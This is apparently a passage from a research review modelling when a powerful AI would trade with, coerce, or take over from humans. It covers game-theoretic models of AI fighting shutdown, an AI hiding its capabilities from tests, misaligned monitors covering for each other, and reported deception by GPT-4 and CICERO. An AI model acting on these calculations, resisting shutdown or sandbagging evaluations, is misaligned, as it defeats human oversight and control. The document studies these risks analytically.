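Thompson takes the idea of an AI that taxes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) was puzzled by the warlords who ruled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily, yet most of them seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. A roving bandit takes what he can and leaves, so people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" who stays and keeps other thieves out can take more in total by taking only part of what people make.

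Olson's ruler chooses the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. Suppose people would produce 100 units without a tax, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. At 50%, they produce 50 units and the ruler gets 25. At 60%, they produce 40 and he gets 24, so he has no reason to go above 50%. He also has a reason to pay for things that make people more productive, but a weaker one than they have. In Olson's example, a ruler who receives a third of any increase in income spends on public goods only as long as each extra unit of spending raises income by at least three. He would turn down a road that cost one unit and raised people's income by two.

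Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf. But ranchers also slaughter cattle, and can switch to a crop that pays better. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted rent-paying tenants because sheep would bring in more. Their lasting interest in the land gave them a reason to remove the people on it.

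Two other observations of Olson's limit the protection that Thompson finds. First, a ruler who expects to lose power soon will confiscate anything worth more than the tax he could collect on it before then. Even an AI that could live forever would be in this position if it expected a newer AI to overthrow it. With a δ of 0.98 but only an even chance of still being in power next period, it would give next period's taxes a weight of 0.49, which is just low enough in the earlier example for it to steal everything. Second, hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep captives, who couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to be worth guarding. If people's wages fell below subsistence, as some of the economic models allow, an AI might have as little reason to rule them.

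In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky model an employer who chooses how much to pay workers and how much force to use. Force works by making it worse for a worker to refuse. It is more useful to an employer who wants more effort, so coercion increases when the workers' product becomes more valuable. Coercion decreases when workers have better alternatives. A shortage of workers can therefore increase or reduce coercion, because it tends to make both their product and their alternatives more valuable. People who can't escape a superintelligence would have no such alternatives, so being more useful to it would bring them more coercion rather than better terms.

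Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, consider an extreme case in which anyone can take anything from anyone weaker, and using force uses up no resources. They show that a stable outcome exists, in which the strongest agent takes the things it likes best, the second strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. The outcome is stable because nobody wants anything that a weaker agent has.

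The outcome is also efficient, which means that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. So once the strong have finished taking, no trade would benefit both sides. An outcome can be efficient even if the weak are left with little or nothing.

The weak keep something in this model only because Piccione and Rubinstein limit how much each agent can consume. Without a limit, they note, the strongest agent would get everything. This limit is reasonable for a person choosing food or a house, but an AI with an insatiable goal would have none. They suggest the limit could also represent how much an agent can guard, which might restrain a young AI more than a mature one. Their basic model also starts with goods that already exist, so the strong don't have to worry about whether the weak will keep producing. That worry restrains Thompson's AI when people have nowhere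 to go, but it would disappear if machines could do the producing.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, ask when an AI would leave people's resources alone. They divide the universe into regions and suppose that the AI doesn't care what happens in the region where people live. They prove that the AI will interfere there if it can get more resources out of the region than it puts in, and if those resources let it achieve more elsewhere. An AI that cares slightly about the region will still interfere if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

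They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The AI can burn any bit to get one unit of energy, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible outside the human region. Suppose the human region has four bits and there are five 0s outside it. If the AI leaves the human bits alone, the best it can do is burn two of the 0s and turn two others into 1s. If it burns the four human bits, it has enough energy to turn four 0s into 1s.

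The AI in this model trades with people only as long as trade gets it more than it could take by force or other means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect this of a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but not of one that could rearrange the human region as it liked. They estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that its plants and other living matter contain about 100 million joules on average. The living matter therefore holds only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, so most of the long-run gain from replacing people would come from the land they occupied.

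The theorems are simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the idea obvious. The AI in their model always finds the best plan, however hard it is to work out. Other agents appear only as part of the environment, whose reactions the AI can predict. Resistance could still make people's resources not worth taking, but the model doesn't specify when it would. Thompson's games are more informative about this because they include people's responses to theft.

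The toy universe also makes the step from "resources are useful" to "an AI would take everyone's" look easier than it is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that AIs with many different goals would seek power, but proves that this doesn't rank all of an AI's options. For example, keeping people might give an AI more workers, while replacing them might give it more land. If neither option gave it more power overall, we couldn't predict which it would choose just from knowing that it sought power.

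*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that most of us sometimes pursue money and other kinds of power, and that predicting a catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In the toy universe, how far the AI goes depends on how many 0s it has left to change. It burns all four of people's bits if it has five 0s left, but if it has only two, it could burn two bits and have no use for the rest.

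## Contracts and law between humans and AIs

Thompson asks whether an AI that can usually take what people have would rather leave them something. Salib and Goldstein study a more even contest, in which people and a misaligned AI could each hope to defeat the other but would both suffer heavy losses if they tried. They argue that today's law pushes the two sides towards a fight, and that both would have a reason to keep the peace if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue.

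### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as one player and AIs as another, much as political scientists treat states. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

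| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. So in this Prisoner's Dilemma, both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked.

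The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. They reflect the assumptions that the winner gets to use the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Both sides also have reason to fight to the finish. An AI that killed only the executive who was about to shut it down would soon face a much larger group of people.

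Today's law increases the risk of conflict with a misaligned AI. A company that replaces the AI with a more obedient one keeps all the benefit. But the AI would expect the police and the government to take the company's side, so if it fought back, everyone would be in danger. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects people to shut it down. By contrast, the AI in Thompson's first game still has something to lose, so fines deter it.

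### Why a promise of good treatment isn't enough

A simple remedy would be a law against deleting AIs or changing their goals without their consent, but companies could still make an AI work for them all day. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this game, people either exploit the AI or ignore it, and the AI either obeys or attacks. If people exploit the AI and it obeys, people get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. This outcome is stable because the AI would get only 1,000 by attacking, and people would get only 3,000 by ignoring it.

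The law works by giving the AI 1,500 of the 5,000 that people would have got by attacking an AI that didn't fight back. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and people will prefer this arrangement to ignoring the AI only if they give up less than 2,000. But no law of this kind would keep the peace if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because people would then be willing to give up less than 999, which isn't enough for the AI.

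Under this arrangement, people would also put themselves in danger by becoming kinder. If they stopped exploiting the AI, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

Even where the payoffs make the deal worthwhile, the AI would have reason to doubt that people will keep their promise. Everything it gains under this law comes out of people's share, so a more generous law gives people more to gain by repealing it. If the AI expects them to repeal it eventually, both sides face the same incentives as in the first game.

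### What contracts change

Ordinary trade between strangers can also be a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller get 3 each if the buyer pays and the seller delivers, and 1 each if neither does. But if one of them cheats, by taking the goods without paying or taking the money without delivering, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade.

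Courts change the payoffs by making a cheat pay damages and legal costs. He then gets 2, less than the 3 he would have got by keeping his word. Both sides now do better by performing the contract, and most parties never need to go to court.

People and an AI couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if the AI broke it by overthrowing humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract to swap computing power for a vaccine, because the court and both parties would still exist after a breach. The AI would also need property rights, or anyone could seize what it earned. And it would need the right to sue people who damaged it, or they could force it to work by threatening to damage it.

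One exchange is worth only 3 units, compared with the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the relationship. At one exchange a day, the gains from trade would exceed those from an attack after 1,667 exchanges, or about four and a half years. If both sides expect to trade for at least that long, each does better by keeping the peace. Unlike the promise of good treatment, contracts don't make one side richer at the other's expense, so neither side gains by abolishing them.

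Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect on people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But both cases involved groups of humans with roughly equal abilities, and neither group was about to stop needing the other.

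### How much trade is enough

The figure of 1,667 exchanges assumes that an AI cares as much about the last exchange as the first. Salib and Goldstein remark that a more impatient AI would generally just need more exchanges, but for a sufficiently impatient AI no number is enough. With a discount factor of δ from one exchange to the next, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). This is more than 5,000 only if

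δ > 1 − 3/5,000 = 0.9994.

At one exchange a day, the AI would have to value a payoff a year from now at least 80% as much as the same payoff today. The chance that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If each exchange had a 0.1% chance of being the last, the AI could expect about 1,000 exchanges worth 3,000 units in total, so it would attack. Larger exchanges would make trade much easier to sustain. If each one were worth 300 units, δ would only have to be above 0.94.

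The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with the same total no matter how much it has already earned by trading. In a three-round example from the article's appendix, each round of trade is worth 4 to each side, and a one-sided attack gives the attacker a total of 10. After two rounds, both sides have 8. A third round of trade would bring each to 12, which is more than the 10 from attacking, so neither wants to attack. But an attacker that kept its earlier earnings would finish with 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round, and since both would see this coming, they would attack in the first.

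Past trade does little to restrain an AI that can keep what it has earned, because the AI will compare the gains from an attack with the gains from future trade. Peace requires that neither side can foresee a last round of trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation emerges in their model only if the number of rounds has no fixed limit.

Even with no last round, each side has to trust the other. If people are about to attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by continuing to trade. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because each side prefers peace only if it expects the other to be peaceful. How sure the AI has to be that people will stay peaceful depends on how much trade is worth to it.

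| Total value of trade to the AI | How likely peace must be for the AI to risk it |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | More than 99.9% |
| 6,000 | More than 50% |
| 10,000 | More than 17% |

If trade were worth 5,001 units, only just more than a one-sided attack, almost any suspicion would be enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than this in the long run. They also suggest giving AIs rights early, while people could still easily make them work for nothing. Giving up that free labor would be a believable sign that people meant to cooperate.

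### How strong an AI the argument covers

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, meaning roughly human level with wide margins on both sides. They leave out systems like GPT-4, which their owners could switch off at any time. They also leave out AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, because giving those AIs rights would not affect whether they attacked.

Their argument wouldn't apply to an AI that had nothing to fear from a war with humans and nothing to gain from trade. They conclude that only an extremely powerful AI would be in this position, and they don't assume that every superintelligence would be that powerful. To have nothing to fear from a war, an AI would need weapons that took few resources to make, killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and worked too fast for people to wreck those things out of spite. To have nothing to gain from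 trade, it might need so much time, energy and computing power that it never had to choose between uses for them.

But an AI could have good reason to attack long before war would do it no harm and trade with humans would be worthless. It would only need to gain more from war than it lost, including the value of trade. In Restrepo's model, people's work always has some value, but eventually becomes such a tiny part of the economy that even a small gain from taking their land could outweigh it.

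Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage to keep trade valuable, but accept Smith's exception for an AI that is short of energy. They think greater power might remove this danger. An AI that needed energy could build fusion reactors, after which chips might become the scarce resource. But an AI that became extremely good at making chips could just as easily run short of energy to power them.

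In episode 44 of his podcast AXRP (2025), Daniel Filan raised two objections with Salib. Wages might be too low to live on, which is a familiar problem, and an AI might find it too hard to explain a job to a person. Even sweeping around the AI's servers could be hard to explain, because the servers might be so finely tuned that the sweeper could touch some parts only with one kind of broom and other parts not at all. The AI might find it easier to do the sweeping itself. Salib agreed that both things could happen and said he would like to know much more about how likely they were.

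Giving AIs rights could also help them stop needing people, because an AI could spend its earnings on weapons or on making itself more intelligent. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to disclose how they used their computing power, and they couldn't improve their own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much power the AI gained from a violation, because the violation might not have hurt anyone yet. AIs would have no right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities secret.

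An AI that makes money from trade has something to lose by breaking these rules, unlike one that expects people to delete it. But the rules would restrain it only as long as people could enforce them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts.

### When one side is growing stronger

AIs will probably improve faster than people do. Filan asked Salib whether people might then attack before the AI became too strong, and whether the AI might expect this and attack even earlier. He mentioned an argument he attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it might as well do it today.

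Salib said this should make people "medium worried". If both sides could predict that trade would soon stop being worthwhile, they would expect a war then and so would start one now. It might therefore be safer if nobody knew how long people would remain useful, or at least, as Filan suggested, if the AI didn't. But a superintelligence would probably work this out before long.

The political scientist James Fearon analysed the same difficulty between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want, so they should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 40% is better than war. But a deal also has to last. If one side is growing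 stronger, there is a commitment problem, because that side can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it could get better ones by force.

Suppose people and an AI have 100 units to divide every year for ten years, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of this and give the winner the rest. If each side is equally likely to win, attacking now would give each an average of 40 units a year, or 400 over the ten years. Splitting everything equally would give each 500, so both should prefer peace.

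Now suppose that from the second year on, the AI would have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 72 units a year from war, so it wouldn't accept less than that in peacetime, which would leave people at most 28. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units in the first year, they would have only 352 after ten years. They would do better by attacking at once, although a lasting agreement would have been better for both sides. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces wars like this to large and rapid shifts in power.

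Trade could prevent this war by giving the two sides more to divide. If it added 5 units a year and people got all of them, people would have 402 units after ten years, just enough to make waiting worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein are therefore right that trade can help with a commitment problem when a bare promise can't. But the less the AI would lose by fighting, the more trade is needed. If the AI could win from the second year on without destroying anything, it would want at least 90 units a year, and trade would have to add more than 21 units a year.

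Besides shifts in power, disagreement about who would win makes two sides more likely to fight, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein don't want AIs to have a right to privacy. Salib told Filan that wars can also start because a leader stands to gain even though the country loses, or because the two sides want something they can't share, such as world domination.

### How much an AI would gain by fighting

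A model from January 2026 calculates when an AI would rather fight than live with the risk that people will shut it down. In the model, which comes from Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, the AI gets a reward of 1 in every period it keeps running. People shut it down with probability p in each period. It can end this risk by taking over, which costs it C and the reward for one period. If δ is its discount factor, its net gain from fighting is

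(δ/(1 − δ) − C) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

The part in brackets is what the AI gets by taking over, and the rest is what it gets by staying peaceful. If δ is 0.99 and p is 1%, taking over is worth 99 − C and staying peaceful is worth about 50, so the AI fights unless that would cost it at least 49 periods of reward. If δ is 0.9 and p is 10%, it fights only if the cost is below about 3.7. If δ is 0.5, it doesn't fight even if it has a 50% chance of being shut down in each period and taking over costs nothing beyond the lost period.

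Saklakov then lets people respond. If the AI's net gain from fighting is negative, people can safely trust it, and peace is stable. If the net gain is zero or more, people expect an attack and try to shut the AI down first. In practice, people would have to estimate the gain, and their fear could increase it, because an AI that expects people to shut it down soon has more reason to fight.

In the model, a takeover always succeeds, which makes fighting look better than it may be. Suppose δ is 0.99, p is 1%, C is 10, and an AI gets nothing if its takeover fails. It should then fight only if its chance of success is above about 61%. This is an obstacle for an AI of moderate power, but it might not be one for a superintelligence.

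The model also assumes that the AI earns the same reward with or without people, which leaves out trade. With the same numbers, and an AI certain to win, trade would have to raise the AI's reward by about 77% to make peace worthwhile for it. People would struggle to add that much if their work were a small part of the economy. Cutting the risk of shutdown from 1% to just under 0.125% per period would also make peace worthwhile. So a guarantee against shutdown could do more for peace than trade, provided the AI believed it. Trade might help make the guarantee believable, because people who would lose a valuable partner by shutting the AI down have less reason to break it.

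### Contracts that people can't check

A court can enforce a contract only if it can tell whether both sides kept it. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI gets a payoff of 3 for keeping a contract, 2 for breaking it if a court makes it pay, and 5 for breaking it if nobody stops it. If people notice a breach with probability d, breaking the contract yields 5 − 3d on average. This is less than 3 only if people notice more than two-thirds of breaches.

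For some products, a human buyer could easily check whether an AI had kept its promise. If it agreed to remove a mole from her back, she could see whether the mole was gone. It would be much harder to check a program for running a power station if the AI had hidden a back door in it. She could hold back payment until the program had worked for a year, but the back door might do nothing until the second year. If she can't tell good programs from bad ones, she may refuse to buy any, like a used-car buyer who knows nothing about engines, and even an honest AI would then lose sales.

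Reputation can serve some of the same purposes as courts. Filan pointed out that people rarely sue over small losses. When his phone was stolen in Britain, going back to pursue the matter would have cost him more than the phone was worth. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot but said it works best in small communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Strangers also need law, especially when a lot of money is involved. An AI that sold millions of small services would have a valuable reputation to protect, but it would lose that reputation only if its customers noticed it cheating them.

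Today's AIs have already deceived people they were dealing with. Salib and Goldstein describe a safety test in which GPT-4 had to get a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind. They also mention CICERO, Meta's AI for playing the strategy game Diplomacy. CICERO plays better than the average person, partly because it persuades people to form alliances with it and then breaks them. CICERO's behavior is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it sounds, because nobody enforces alliances in Diplomacy and human players break them too. Breaking them is roughly what the trading game predicts when there are no courts.

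Other systems have agreed to bad deals for the companies using them. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer a discount that the airline hadn't authorised, and another company's chatbot let a customer talk it into 80% off an £8,000 order. Salib and Goldstein compare such systems to children, who in most American states can cancel most of their contracts because they might agree to something foolish. They would give AIs contract rights as soon as the AIs could reliably use them to their own advantage. A superintelligence could easily do that, and the people who signed contracts with it would need the kind of protection the law gives children.

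## How human bargaining power changes as AI grows more capable

A lasting peace with a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be a good deal for people. Mohseni asks what terms people could get by bargaining with an AI, and how those terms would change as the AI became more capable, leaving aside whether the two sides would fight. Using a mathematical model, he argues that people could end up worse off than they were before AI, even under an agreement that both sides prefer to no agreement.

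### Two ways to measure a bargain

Imagine a village that catches 100 tonnes of fish a year. A trawler company arrives, and its ships can catch most of the fish first, which would leave the village 40 tonnes. The company offers the villagers 50 tonnes a year if they repair its nets. They accept because 50 is better than 40, and the company gains too, but the villagers end up with half of what they had before the company arrived.

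The 40 tonnes are the village's disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Bargaining theory predicts how two sides will divide the gains from a deal, but it guarantees only that each side gets at least its disagreement point. The 100 tonnes are the village's baseline. Humanity's baseline is how well off people were before AI, and the theory doesn't rule out a disagreement point below that.

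Biologists call a relationship between two species a mutualism if each does better than it would without the other. The village and the company don't meet that standard. Mohseni applies it to people and AI because it matches the optimists' hope that AI will leave people better off.

The talks could fail without leading to war. An AI that outbid people for land and energy would leave them with less to fall back on, much as the trawlers did.

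### The model

People and the AI divide one unit of resources. If people get a share x, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI brings better technology, which raises s. If s is 5, people need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 is 1. Call this share x_h.

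The AI gets the rest and turns it into whatever it wants, such as paperclips. Its capability κ is how much it can make from each unit of resources. It works at full productivity only if people get at least a share x̄, which keeps their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full rate. This fraction measures the AI's independence from humans, ranging from 0 if it can't make anything without them to 1 if it loses nothing by doing without them.

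An indifferent AI that gives people a share x, and so keeps them productive, makes κ(1 − x). If it had all the resources and no human help, it would make κθ. It therefore gains from cooperating only if x is less than 1 − θ. People need more than x_h to be better off than before, and at least x̄ to stay productive. A share that satisfies everyone exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

With s = 5 and x̄ = 0.1, exchange can keep people above their baseline only while θ is below 0.8. The table shows what happens as the AI becomes more independent, assuming people would lose half their old payoff if talks failed.

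| Independence θ | Most the AI would give people | People's payoff if they get that much | People's payoff if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 0.85 | 15% | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | Nothing | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability. Making the AI a thousand times more capable multiplies what it can make with people and what it can make without them by the same amount, so it would still give up the same share of its output for their help. In this model, people lose bargaining power because the AI stops needing them, and greater capability matters mainly because it might lead to that.

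The condition also limits how much comparative advantage can help people. If they are of any use to the AI, θ is below 1. But an AI with a θ of 0.95 loses only 5% of its output without them, while they need 20% of the resources to be as well off as before.

### Who gets the gains

Exchange can leave people below their baseline even while the AI depends on them completely. An AI with all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working or enough to stop them from walking away, whichever is more. In the table, it gives them a tenth of the resources, and their payoff is 0.39. Bargaining power in the model stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer.

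Mohseni illustrates this with a path along which the AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. People fall below their baseline while the AI can still produce only about a third of its full output without them. He also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. In 62% of them, there was a share that would benefit both sides, but the two sides agreed on such a share in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely each outcome is.

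Competition between AIs would help people up to a point. If two AIs with a θ of 0.5 both wanted the same workers, they could bid people's share up to 50%. If θ were 0.85, neither would offer more than 15%.

Competition between people weakens their bargaining power. Suppose two regions can each supply the only part that an AI can't make, and the AI needs just one of them. Each region had 6 units of income before AI and would have 3 without a deal. If one asks for 10, the other can win the contract by asking for 9, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 3. Both regions are then worse off than before AI, even if the part is worth a million units to the AI.

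A group keeps its leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. The two regions could do this by agreeing to sell only together, and so could a small group that owned all the chip factories. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline without any goodwill from the AI until θ passes 0.92, while the rest of the population already needs a great deal of goodwill when θ is 0.5. He gets this gap by assuming that the rest have less bargaining power and would lose more if the talks failed. When he gives them the same advantages as the elite, they need no goodwill at 0.5 either.

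Some proposals would keep AI under control by controlling its chips. Whoever controlled the chips would have leverage over the AI, but most people would benefit only if that person or group shared the gains.

### What people could threaten to destroy

People might also have leverage because they could do damage if the talks failed. Let γ be the damage they could do, as a fraction of what the AI could make with all the resources and full productivity. With the numbers above, people can stay above their baseline only if

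(1 − θ) + γ > 0.2.

If the AI didn't need people at all, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output. If it still needed them for a tenth of its output, they would have to be able to destroy more than another tenth.

Mohseni expects this leverage to fade because γ is the fraction of the AI's output that people could destroy. If they could destroy 3 units, that would be 30% of what an AI with a κ of 10 could make, but only 3% with a κ of 100. To keep their leverage, people would have to become more dangerous as fast as the AI became more productive. An AI facing this threat would also do better if people didn't exist, so it would have a reason to look for a way to disarm them.

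Being able to hold on to resources would have much the same effect as being able to destroy output. The model assumes that if talks fail, the AI gets as much as if it had all the resources. This assumption favors the AI, because people may still keep some of theirs. If people could defend 30% of the resources against an AI that wanted them, a fully independent AI would have only 70% to fall back on. People would then stay above their baseline, since they need only 20%.

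### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once the AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, people can stay above their baseline only if it cares about them. The AI's alignment, α, is the weight it gives to people's payoff, from 0 if it is completely indifferent to them to 1 if it cares about nothing else. Its own goal gets the remaining 1 − α.

If the AI leaves people the share x_h, it gives up κx_h of its own output, and people get their baseline payoff b_H, which is 0.632. It prefers this to keeping everything only if α × b_H is more than (1 − α) × κx_h. Rearranging gives a lower bound on alignment:

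α > κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

If x_h is 0.2 and κ is 10, the AI gives up 2 units of output by leaving people their share, and the bound is 2/2.632, or about 0.76. If κ is 100, the AI gives up 20 units, and the bound rises to 20/20.632, or about 0.97.

Reaching the bound may not be enough, because an AI with all the bargaining power stops giving when it values its next unit of output more than the extra benefit to people, which shrinks as they get more. The AI would need an α of about 0.84 when κ is 10 and 0.98 when κ is 100.

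These numbers depend on the units. If κ counts paperclips, switching to boxes of ten turns a κ of 100 into 10 and lowers the bound from 0.97 to 0.76, although the AI has not changed. An alignment of 0.97 is therefore not a testable target. The result does show that, for any fixed choice of units, the required alignment approaches 1 as κ grows.

Even this depends on the AI having insatiable goals. Mohseni looked at settings in which the AI was very independent, bargained well and could do people a lot of harm. The median alignment required in those settings was 0.98 if the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it didn't.

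An AI might also learn to care about something that only roughly tracks people's welfare, such as how satisfied they say they are. This lowers its effective alignment. If the AI has an α of 0.8 but its measure captures only half of any real change in welfare, it bargains like an AI with an α of about 0.67. That would be too low even when κ is 10.

### Stopping in time

People might refuse to let AI become independent once they saw that development was heading that way. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. After the first, people can either halt development and keep their current terms or let the AI become more capable and bargain again.

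In his example, κ rises from 2 to 100 between the periods, and s rises from 3 to 10. An indifferent AI that still depends heavily on people gives them about 62% of the resources in the first period, which gives them a payoff of about 0.84. With the better technology of the second period, they could get the same payoff from 19% of the resources, and the AI would make about 81 units instead of 0.76. Both sides would gain if the AI could credibly promise people slightly more than 19%. But if it no longer needed them, it would have no reason to keep the promise, and they would be left with about 0.13, so they do better by halting.

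This is the same commitment problem that can start wars. A device that bound the AI to its promise would solve it, but the device would have to keep binding an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it. Mohseni recommends building such devices while people can still halt development, because the terms have to be bargained over and people will have less to bargain with later.

A partly aligned AI can make the problem worse. In the same example, in 65% of cases when α is 0 and 86% when α is 0.8, people halt development that could have benefited both sides. The better-aligned AI gives them such good terms in the first period that they have more to lose by continuing development. The problem disappears only when α reaches about 0.995.

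People would also have to know when to halt development, and the AI might hide how capable it had become. If tests had a 30% chance of exposing the deception, the AI would benefit from hiding its abilities as long as the loss from hiding them was less than 70% of what it stood to gain from continued development. An aligned AI would have the same incentive if it wanted to go on existing and helping people, so concealment wouldn't show that an AI was misaligned. Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt shouldn't depend on capability alone, since that gives every capable AI a reason to underperform.

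In the model, humanity is a single player that can stop AI development whenever it chooses. In reality, governments and companies would have to stop together, and some might expect to be among the few who keep their leverage.

### When misaligned AIs spread

Even an AI that cared enough about people might not stay that way, because developers copy, modify and retire AI systems all the time. Mohseni supposes that each version of an AI spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned version leaves people a share x_a, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch the misaligned version with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. It spreads at the expense of the aligned one if

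σ × q < x_a.

Suppose aligned AIs leave 20% of their resources to people. If monitors catch 30% of misaligned AIs and take half of what each one has, misaligned AIs lose 15% on average. That is less than aligned AIs give up, so misaligned AIs take over. If monitors catch half of them, the average loss is 25%, and misaligned AIs die out. If aligned AIs leave more to people, monitors have to catch more misaligned AIs or take more from each one.

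Deterring cheating gets harder if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report each other. If monitors detect 50% of cheating when all of them are honest, the tipping point comes when 20% of the AIs are misaligned. At 10%, the honest monitors still catch enough cheating to drive the misaligned AIs out, but at 30% the expected loss from cheating is only 17.5%, which is too low to stop them from spreading.

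One generous AI among many wouldn't solve this. AIs that care about people all benefit when any one of them helps, so each would rather leave the giving to the others. An AI that gives also grows more slowly than one that doesn't, so its share of total resources shrinks.

It is an open question whether versions of AI would spread in this way. At present, developers and customers decide which versions spread, so the process looks more like breeding animals than natural selection. Mohseni allows for this by counting it as a sanction when a developer retires a model or a customer stops using it. A retired model loses everything, so σ is 1, and in the example above developers would have to catch only slightly more than a fifth of misaligned models. That might be feasible while people can still understand what the models are doing.

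### Mitochondria, fungi and horses

Mohseni argues that nature's many lasting partnerships between very unequal partners don't contradict his conclusion, because they last either when the stronger partner still needs what the weaker one does or when it controls the weaker one's reproduction. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that moved into larger cells and stayed. Most of their genes have since moved to the host cell's nucleus, which gives the host control.

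At least one group of organisms has lost its mitochondria. Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, searched the genomes of three species of oxymonads, single-celled organisms that live in animals' guts, and found no trace of mitochondria. They think a common ancestor lost its mitochondria about 100 million years ago. According to *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata*, the lineage had probably already acquired bacterial genes that could replace an essential piece of mitochondrial machinery. A close relative has those genes and still has a reduced mitochondrion.

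Many plants trade sugar for minerals with fungi in their roots. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* identifies about 25 separate times that seed plants completely gave up one type of fungal partner. The change lasted only when the plant had found another partner or another way to get minerals.

These cases support the claim that a partner becomes dispensable once a substitute exists. They also show how long dependence can last, since biologists know of only one group that has lost its mitochondria. But substitutes arise by chance in evolution, while an AI could set out to build them.

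Biology gives less support to the idea that a partnership survives only if someone punishes cheats. Bumblebees often bite through the base of a flower and take the nectar without pollinating it. *The Hole Truth*, an article about this behaviour, notes that cheats are everywhere in nature, but that biologists have found few convincing examples of effective sanctions against them. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, each partner's success affects the other's, so a fungus that weakened its plant would eventually go hungry. This dependence restrains the fungus without any monitoring, but it wouldn't restrain an AI that didn't need people.

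Domestic animals have become numerous, but on their owners' terms. The number of American horses even recovered after machines took over their work. Kilby, in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, estimates that there were about ten million after fifty years of growth, more than three times as many as in 1960. The recovery was largely due to people who enjoy riding, so in Mohseni's terms the horses benefited from care rather than exchange. People who depended on an AI in this way would be its pets or livestock, which is the outcome that those who hope for a partnership want to avoid.

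### Cheap to keep, easy to ignore

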